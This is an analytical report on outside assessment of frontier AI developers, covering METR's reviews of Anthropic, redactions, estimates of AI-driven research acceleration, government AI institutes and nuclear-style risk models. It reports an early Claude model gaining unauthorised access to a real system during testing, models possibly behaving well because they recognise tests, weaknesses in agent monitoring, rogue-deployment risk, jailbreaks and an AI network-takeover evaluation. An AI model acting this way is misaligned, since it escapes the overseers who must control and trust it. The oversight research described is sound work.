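- Assessors should have full editorial control. They should have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
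- Assessors should disclose their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to the developer's board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests such as security and intellectual property.
- Developers should not retaliate against assessors for unflattering conclusions, and assessors' funding should survive such conclusions.
- Assessors should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

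METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to meeting these conditions, although the letter's exception for data belonging to customers and other third parties doesn't cover the exclusion of model architecture. SecureBio doesn't have full editorial control, since Anthropic must approve its review. OpenAI's list of approved staff conflicts with the condition on private conversations. Several signatories work for the assessors in the table, so the letter partly describes terms they want for themselves, but most of these terms would also help readers judge the assessors' work.

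The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard terms for outside evaluations, as a first step toward making such conditions standard. Early adopters include METR (for the *Frontier Risk Report*), SecureBio and Transluce. No one can force a developer to accept either set of terms. The White House accord that several developers signed in September includes independent evaluation, but Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

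In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The next two require progressively deeper access and less trust in the company's word. The highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The Hugging Face investigation would probably rank near the bottom, because it was short and relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. METR's team at Anthropic should be able to reach a higher level, but it still depends on the company's cooperation.

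### Goodwill and small teams

Assessors themselves have provided the best evidence that they worry about losing access. Wijk and colleagues write that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies. They knew that their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

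METR defends its independence mainly by saying that it doesn't need the companies' money. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. The team used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation, which is less than 1% of that sum, so METR could afford to pay for this kind of use itself. But donors can't provide access to unreleased models, so independent funding solves only part of the problem.

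METR has still published criticism of developers. It thought the evidence in Anthropic's February report was inadequate, and it found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. Both companies continued to work with it. This suggests that developers don't cut ties with an assessor over ordinary criticism, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a finding serious enough to delay a major release.

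Team size is a more practical limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". If a developer has 10,000 long transcripts and 10 of them contain serious misbehaviour, a team that reads 300 at random has only a 26% chance of finding at least one of the 10. Reading 3,000 would raise the chance to 97%. AI agents can help a team read more transcripts, but the Hugging Face investigators found theirs unreliable.

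Small teams do better when the question is narrow. One METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, and one METR and one Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI. Someone trying to break a monitor needs only one way past it, but an assessor has to consider every important route to harm before concluding that a company's overall risk is low, and six people may well miss some.

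### Staff, shares and shared beliefs

Developers also have reasons to distrust assessors who work with several companies. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators discussed having developers' employees observe embedded teams at work, and barring assessors from being embedded at two developers at once. Observers would make it harder for staff to speak freely. The ban would limit leaks, but it would also shrink an already small pool of qualified people and make developers harder to compare.

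METR argues that it can protect secrets without such measures. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by codename. But METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It said it believed the attackers had accessed no sensitive information.

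People also move between assessors and developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Such moves give assessors useful knowledge of how developers operate, but an assessor who hopes to join a developer later may hesitate to embarrass it. Requiring embedded assessors to wait before joining the company would help. The Forum doesn't specifically ask for this in its letter, though it does want assessors to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.

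Shares create a more direct conflict, since a damaging report could reduce their value. Anthropic says its outside assessors should hold no stake in the company, and METR won't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. A donor who had invested in a developer, or had left one and kept shares, would have much the same financial interest as those employees. Goodfire has a different potential conflict, which is that a developer might buy it. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money is good evidence of commitment to independence, but Goodfire's owners still have a reason to stay on good terms with potential buyers.

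Ties to the effective altruism movement raise a different problem, because they can influence what assessors believe before they see any evidence. Members of the movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them see advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. METR's donors include Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which have roots in the movement, and large foundations that don't. METR's public list of donors doesn't include how much each one gave.

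Any bias could go in either direction. Assessors who already believe that AI is very dangerous may overestimate the risk from a particular model, or they may be too lenient towards a developer whose staff share their concerns. Refusing company money doesn't prevent either error. Adding more assessors from the same circles wouldn't help much, because they would probably share the bias. The letter's condition that developers embed organisations with differing viewpoints would help more, provided that some of those organisations start from different assumptions about AI risk.

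## Do outside assessors agree with the developers?

Outside assessors usually accept the developer's conclusion but find fault with the argument for it. Almost all of the public record comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic. In each of five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed that the risk in question was low or very low. But in one case it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. In the latest review, it thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed a warning threshold that the company had publicly said it hadn't reached.

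### Two reviews of sabotage risk

The first review covered Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by misaligned models. Anthropic rated this risk very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and for future models within a stated scope. METR agreed with the rating in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025). It had read drafts both with and without Anthropic's redactions, so it could judge whether the redacted passages mattered.

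In February 2026, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the same rating. METR again read the unredacted report, and also used its own estimate of how long a software task the model could complete and preliminary results from unpublished tests. It agreed with the rating again, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. METR mainly doubted Anthropic's alignment assessment. The model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it could easily have missed more.

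METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence now looks a bit weaker. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's own search for such incidents had missed the relevant transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material to share with METR.

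The incident happened in testing, so METR's statement about public use was still true. But the company still hadn't noticed this serious incident with the same model a month or two later, which is a reason to give less weight to an absence of known incidents. It also suggests that outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer reads anything, because someone has to collect the records.

METR published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, one of the original version from 11 February and one of a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR recommends the first to readers because it describes the report as METR originally received it. If readers saw only the second, a developer could correct its mistakes after seeing a critical review and appear never to have made them.

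### The missing survey answer

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic claimed a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its case relied heavily on a survey of its own staff.

METR thought the survey was poor evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions was a problem. In earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary.

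The sample size and the missing answer both matter. Suppose a company asks 20 staff whether a model could replace a researcher. Nineteen say no, and one leaves the question blank. If the company counts the blank as a no, the result looks unanimous, although that person may have had doubts. Even 20 actual noes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to 14% of all staff thinking that the model could do it.

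METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument covered what would happen if AI automated research completely, but left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before then. By November, this had become the main point of disagreement.

METR agreed with Anthropic's "very low" rating, but wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had relied solely on the evidence in the report. It based its agreement on evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR's agreement with the rating is therefore not an endorsement of Anthropic's argument for it.

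### Two reviews of the August report

Jurkovic and colleagues published the first of METR's two reviews of the August 2026 Risk Report on 20 October. They describe this review, which covers the misalignment section, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but had no new evidence to check its facts against. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but kept all of its conclusions. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

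On 5 November, METR reviewed the section on automated research with far more information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, November 2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is reached when AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

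Anthropic was less certain in private than in public that the speed-up from AI was below a factor of two. Its public report acknowledged a considerable speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the numbers in that version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one key measure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

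A reader of Anthropic's public version would reasonably have concluded that the threshold was still some way off. The wording wasn't simply false, because the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But only someone with the private version could have noticed how the two differed, which is probably the best argument in the record for giving outsiders access.

### How much faster is research at Anthropic?

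The November review was part of a much larger study. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Most of the detailed findings below come from long extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 staff, though not on the most sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

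METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on the index was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A ratio like this depends on the earlier pace as much as on the recent one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the earlier pace in the example were a more typical 13 points a year, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of only about 1.5 times. The index also consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on messier work could be slower.

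Several estimates are now in circulation, and they differ mostly in which models they include and how they analyse the scores.

| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| METR, using Anthropic's index with unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
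| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 | 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) |

Including the unreleased models affects the apparent trend as well as the size of the estimate. When they are included, Mowshowitz explains, Anthropic's faster pace appears to continue. Someone looking only at public models could argue that the company made a single jump with its Mythos models and then returned to its old pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models that METR covered, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic had already disclosed Model 2 in its August report, but Models 3 and 4 finished training after the period that report covers.

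METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

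Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. Even if the figure were accurate, the company would not be moving 12 times as fast. Suppose half of a project's time goes to staff work and half to waiting for experiments. If AI speeds up the staff work 12-fold but does not speed up the experiments, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.85 times.

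The amount of code is another indirect measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the additional code is as good and as concise as the old code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Doubling a researcher's output is also different from doubling the pace at which models improve, for the reason given in the example above.

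### Is Anthropic measuring the same thing?

Anthropic's own estimates were not far from METR's. Mowshowitz reports that in September Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Opus 5.5. As a lower limit, this is compatible with METR's 1.9. Anthropic's estimate of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 is easier to compare. METR explained that its figure was higher because it had data from newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

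However, neither the 1.7 nor the 1.9 directly answers whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The estimates compare the recent pace of progress with the pace before October 2025, whatever caused the change. The threshold counts only the acceleration that comes from AI, and compares it with the pace before AI assistance. These two differences push the result in opposite directions:

- If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it accounts for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the extra pace. The speed-up from AI is then about 1.7, which is below the threshold.
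- But researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025. If that help had made them 1.2 times as fast (an invented figure), the total speed-up from AI is 1.2 × 1.72, or about 2.1, which is above it.

Whether the company has crossed the threshold depends on a modest assumption about how useful AI was in 2024 and 2025. METR's word "plausible" seems about right, since neither side has published good enough evidence to support a flat denial.

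Anthropic nevertheless repeated its denial a few days after METR's report, when it released Mythos 5.2 and wrote that internal use of the model did not accelerate its overall AI research by the threshold factor of two. Mowshowitz objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company's own estimate was 1.88 and that it reached 2 or more in 32 of 100 repeated fits to the data. He thinks Anthropic should treat the threshold as crossed. The repeated fits don't establish that it was, since 68 of them fell below 2, but they are hard to reconcile with a confident denial.

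The next day, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold after all. The statement appeared in an update to its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. The threshold applies when Anthropic "observes or expects" enough acceleration, and the company based its decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On this reading, the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. But someone who read only the system card would have got the wrong impression, much like a reader of the public August report. A company can face legal liability for misleading investors in an S-1, which may have encouraged Anthropic to be more forthcoming there.

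When METR's assessment came out, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, said the company planned to publish a fuller analysis of its own pace of progress "in the coming weeks", along with new safety measures (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The Mythos 5.2 system card and the S-1 contain parts of such an analysis, but the promised report doesn't seem to have appeared by the time Mowshowitz wrote about them.

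### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and in the public version it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles to further progress. METR could still share its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

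The public can therefore read METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning behind them. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published index does. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can't tell whether the full report would make them more or less worried.

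McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because a precise account of what doubled Anthropic's pace could help its competitors do the same. But both reasons apply to much the same passages, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much to protect its business.

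Anthropic's formal powers were a poor guide to how much it would remove. It could have vetoed the October review of the misalignment section, but it removed nothing. That review was based on a report that Anthropic had already largely published, so little of the material was still secret. The November assessment used far more sensitive material. An assessor with more access may be able to publish less of its evidence, and the public then has to trust it more.

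A second outside body could reduce this problem by reading the full report and saying whether it supports METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could also obtain information that Anthropic had withheld from METR.

### METR's own assessment of four companies

In all five reviews, METR started from a claim that Anthropic had chosen. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, which it published in May 2026, METR set the question itself. METR (2025) had planned to assess each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and then combine the results into an assessment of the industry. It planned to use tests of the most advanced models, evidence of real-world effects, extrapolation, and information requested from the companies.

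The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR looked at the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a developer operate outside its control. METR (2026) found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring but judged that it would be very hard for current models to defeat. METR also stated that none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

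METR stated its conclusions in words and gave no probability of catastrophe for any company. It also tried to avoid salient comparisons between them. Suppose the yearly risk of a serious rogue deployment is 0.1% at three companies and 2% at the fourth. An assessor could fairly call the risk across the group "low" without mentioning that one company accounts for most of it. An assessor who wants to avoid comparisons also has to leave out unflattering facts that would single out a company. METR's statement about redactions doesn't cover such omissions, because it concerns only what the companies removed.

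Companies could leave the exercise without an announcement, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR accepted these terms for a pilot, and the four competitors might well have refused stricter ones. But under these terms, the report is much better evidence about the kind of risk that exists across the industry than about whether any one company is safe.

### How much is the agreement worth?

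| METR's work | What the developer claimed | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: pilot sabotage report | Risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible | Drafts with and without redactions; other internal material | Agreed |
| March 2026: Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Risk very low but not negligible | Unredacted report; internal material; METR's own tests | Agreed, but several supporting claims were weak |
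| May 2026: automated research, February report | Risk very low | Report and non-public supplement; METR's own tests | Agreed, but the evidence in the report was inadequate |
| May 2026: *Frontier Risk Report* | No single claim under review | Tests and internal information from four companies | Conclusions in words; no probabilities or prominent comparisons |
| 20 October 2026: misalignment, August report | Risk low | Internal version of the report only | Agreed, but questioned the methodology |
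| 5 November 2026: automated research, August report | Risk low; pace not yet doubled by AI | Private report and extensive internal data | Agreed on the risk, but the threshold had plausibly been crossed |
| 5 November 2026: acceleration assessment | No single claim under review | Internal data; about 15 interviews | Pace had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI |

An assessor's agreement is stronger evidence if the assessor would have disagreed with a wrong claim. Suppose METR accepts 95% of correct ratings but also 70% of wrong ones, because the problem is often in something it can't see. Someone who was 90% confident in Anthropic's rating should become only about 92% confident if METR agrees, and should drop to 60% if METR disagrees. These numbers are invented, but a reviewer who has only the developer's document could easily be in this position. Five agreements are not much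 stronger evidence than one if the same information was missing from every review.

Anthropic volunteered for all five reviews, and a developer with a weaker case would have been less likely to invite outside reviewers. METR has done related work for OpenAI, including a risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in 2025, but no company other than Anthropic has had a comparable series of reviews. Anthropic's record is therefore not good evidence that outsiders would also agree with Google, Meta or xAI.

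The record also covers only one assessor, so it can't show whether a more sceptical or more relaxed one would have reached the same conclusions. METR doesn't seem to have just confirmed what it already believed, at least in the acceleration study, since Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

METR's criticisms are more informative than its agreement with Anthropic's "low" risk rating, because METR had little reason to invent them. It found a counting error, misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and public wording that was more reassuring than the private version. None of these changed the rating, perhaps because the models were not yet capable enough for such mistakes to matter. METR and Anthropic could agree on "low" fairly easily while both thought the models were far from being able to cause a catastrophe. They first disagreed openly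 about a threshold when Anthropic's own estimate had come within a few per cent of it.

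## Can government institutes produce their own estimates?

METR can study Anthropic's internal data only because Anthropic allows it. A government could require access by law, and its intelligence agencies may know things about would-be attackers that no developer or non-profit knows. The three government bodies best placed to use these advantages are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office. None of them appears to have published a probability of catastrophe from AI.

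Governments publish risk estimates for other dangers. Britain's 2023 register of national risks put the chance of a pandemic within five years at 5% to 25%, but treated AI as a long-term risk and gave it no score. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. The minister's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), begins by describing what AISI does.

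### What an institute would need

To produce its own estimate, a government institute needs access to an AI model before release, and it has to test the safeguards as well as the model. It also needs intelligence about likely attackers, a model of how harm would occur, and the authority to publish the estimate.

Developers have the best access to their own models, while AISI, like METR, depends on voluntary agreements. In August 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). The next month, there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States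 had access to Mythos 5.1. By October, AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A foreign institute can therefore lose access because of another government as well as a developer.

The US government also relies on developers to volunteer access to their models. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities and explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline,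 if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

Only the EU AI Office has a legal power to demand access. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can require documents, run its own evaluations of a model, including by accessing the source code, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. This power is strongest once a developer has put a model on the European market, so it may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

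Anyone with access can try to break a model's safeguards, so governments have no natural advantage over non-profits at this, but AISI has become good at it. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that by December 2025 AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak (one method that defeats all of a model's safety rules) had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

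An institute's budget affects its estimates, because a tester who stops early will underestimate what a model can do. AISI warned in July that cheap tests may understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

Governments' clearest advantage is in threat intelligence. Nobody can learn the number of would-be attackers by testing a model, but police and intelligence agencies at least know how many plots they have discovered. AISI works with the national security services, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The European Union has no equivalent agency and depends on what its member states share. Developers have some information that governments lack, such as which users ask for help with weapons. Intelligence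 about attackers is much less useful for misalignment, where the best evidence is in the developer's records.

Somebody then has to combine all this in a model of how harm would occur. Righetti did so for bioterrorism without a government's resources. Government weapons scientists could improve on such a model if they have classified knowledge of where most attackers fail. But the public couldn't check an estimate that relied on secret evidence.

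A government institute can be less free to publish than a non-profit. METR has to negotiate publication with the developer, but a government institute may have to satisfy both the developer and its own political superiors. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. It still wasn't publishing in November, when the administration also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for information (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

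### Three institutes compared

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million a year; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million a year from a loan | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Total staff under a third of the UK institute's (July 2026) | More than 125 staff of all kinds (2025) |
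| Legal power to demand access | None | None | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Published output | Evaluations of named models, research and a report on trends | Evaluations of named models until June 2026 | Mainly guidelines and a code of practice for developers |
| Political control | Part of a government department | Part of the Commerce Department; staff asked to report informally to the White House | Part of the European Commission |

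The UK budget and staff figures come from an undated AI Security Institute (AISI) page that still lists the institute under a department the government disbanded in July 2026. The figure of an extra £120 million comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't give the period it covers. If it covered three years, AISI's annual budget would rise by about 60%. The US figure of $10 million has not changed for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Published comparisons put the US budget at between about a sixth and a tenth of the UK's, and they differ partly because some count the loan.

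AISI has published the most about particular models, although it has no legal power. The AI Office has the strongest legal power and has published the least, but this may change because it has had its enforcement powers only since August. It would also need the staff to make use of the access it can demand.

### A network takeover in 32 steps

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which illustrates how far a good capability evaluation still is from a risk estimate. AISI had built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. It estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It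 averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

From this, AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone has given it access to the network and told it to attack. AISI says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the simulated network had no defenders or defensive software and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focused on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first, so AISI didn't take the failure as proof that the model is bad at attacking such equipment.

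The missing alarms could greatly affect the success rate. Suppose the model completes 30% of attacks on an undefended network, and that any attack the defenders notice fails. If they have a 5% chance of noticing each step, the model gets through all 32 steps unnoticed 19% of the time, and about 6% of its attacks succeed. If they have a 20% chance of noticing each step, about 0.02% succeed. Both cases are compatible with AISI's result, although the success rates differ by a factor of more than 200.

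The 30% is also very uncertain after only ten attempts, with the usual 95% confidence interval running from 7% to 65%. A later version of Mythos Preview solved the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. That increase could be luck, but the later version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute noted that later versions of the same model can change the institute's view of what frontier AI can do. An institute that tested only at release would have missed these later results.

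AISI plans to test models against defended networks next. Estimating the yearly risk would still require figures for the number of attackers, the effectiveness of the model's safeguards and the damage from a takeover. AISI is right not to guess these from a test that doesn't measure them, but someone has to estimate them before ministers can decide whether the risk is acceptable.

### How the nuclear regulator keeps its own risk models

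The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) maintains its own risk models of the country's operating nuclear plants and compares the results with those of the companies that run them. No institute does the equivalent for AI. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, builds and updates the NRC's models, which are called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models.

A SPAR model starts with something going wrong, such as a plant losing its outside power supply. It then follows the systems that have to work to keep the reactor safe, and gives each one a probability of failure. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 30 years and has two diesel generators for backup. Each generator fails 2% of the time on its own, and 0.1% of the time something like contaminated fuel disables both. If both fail, there is a 20% chance that the crew can't restore power before the reactor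 core is damaged. The yearly probability of core damage by this route is:

1/30 × (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.001) × 0.2 = 0.0000093, or about 1 in 107,000

(These numbers are invented.) About 70% of the risk comes from the shared cause, even though it happens much less often than a single generator failing. The full model adds up the risk from many such routes.

The NRC depends on operators for much of the information in its risk models, including plant designs, emergency procedures and records of equipment failures. Operators must report significant events to the NRC, and they pool failure records through an industry body. Operators' own risk models are often more detailed, so a large difference between the two results can as easily result from a mistake in the NRC's model as from one in the operator's. The NRC is independent mainly because it does its own calculation and makes the final decision.

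Disagreements usually arise when inspectors find a problem and have to decide how serious it is. Suppose one of the two generators had been broken for six months before anyone noticed. With the numbers above, this would have added about 6 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage. The operator might reply that its crew had a portable generator, so the chance of failing to restore power was 2% instead of 20%. The added risk would then be about 6 in a million.

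The NRC grades such findings by colour. Green means an added risk below 1 in a million, white up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000, and red anything higher. The regulator's figure would make this finding yellow, and the operator's would make it white, which brings less additional inspection. NRC staff send the operator a preliminary grade, and the operator can respond in writing or at a meeting. The NRC then decides, and the operator has a limited right of appeal within the agency. By this stage, both sides know that they disagree about whether the portable generator would have worked, which engineers can investigate. METR and Anthropic had no comparable way to resolve their disagreement about the early-warning threshold.

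Nuclear regulators can produce their own risk estimates partly because they have decades of data on components. If 100 reactors each test two generators every month, they run 2,400 tests a year. At one failure per 200 tests, they would record about 120 failures in ten years, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 20%. Researchers can then estimate the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of a reactor's parts, without having to observe many meltdowns.

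AI has few parts with failure records as useful as those of diesel generators. Developers replace models within months, so one model's record may be little help in predicting the next one's failures. Unlike generator failures, failures of AI safeguards can be deliberate, because attackers look for the weakest one. A misaligned AI system might also defeat several safeguards at once, and the chance of that would be far harder to estimate than the chance that bad fuel disables several generators.

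Even with good component data, a regulator can miss a route to disaster, and its own risk model helps least when it leaves out the same failure as the operator's. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. The NRC had been worried about cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid, and had let the operator delay an inspection for those cracks by several weeks.

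An AI institute could still copy some of this by using a standard model structure for all developers, running its own calculation, and publishing which inputs it and the developer disagree about. It would also need developers to report failures. A House of Commons committee listed the lack of compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten weaknesses in British AI safeguards (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). A record of near misses would show how often particular safeguards fail outside tests, though it wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe.

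### Can governments do this well?

Pay is a problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that experts in AI testing could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty". A bill in the House of Representatives would give CAISI $20 million a year, although its sponsor thinks the centre needs about $100 million. AISI has shown that a government can hire over 100 technical staff if it spends enough. Its leaders include people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it has the same difficulty as METR with staff moving between assessors and developers. An institute could also be funded by fees instead of taxes. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees that operators must pay by law, and operators cannot choose a different regulator.

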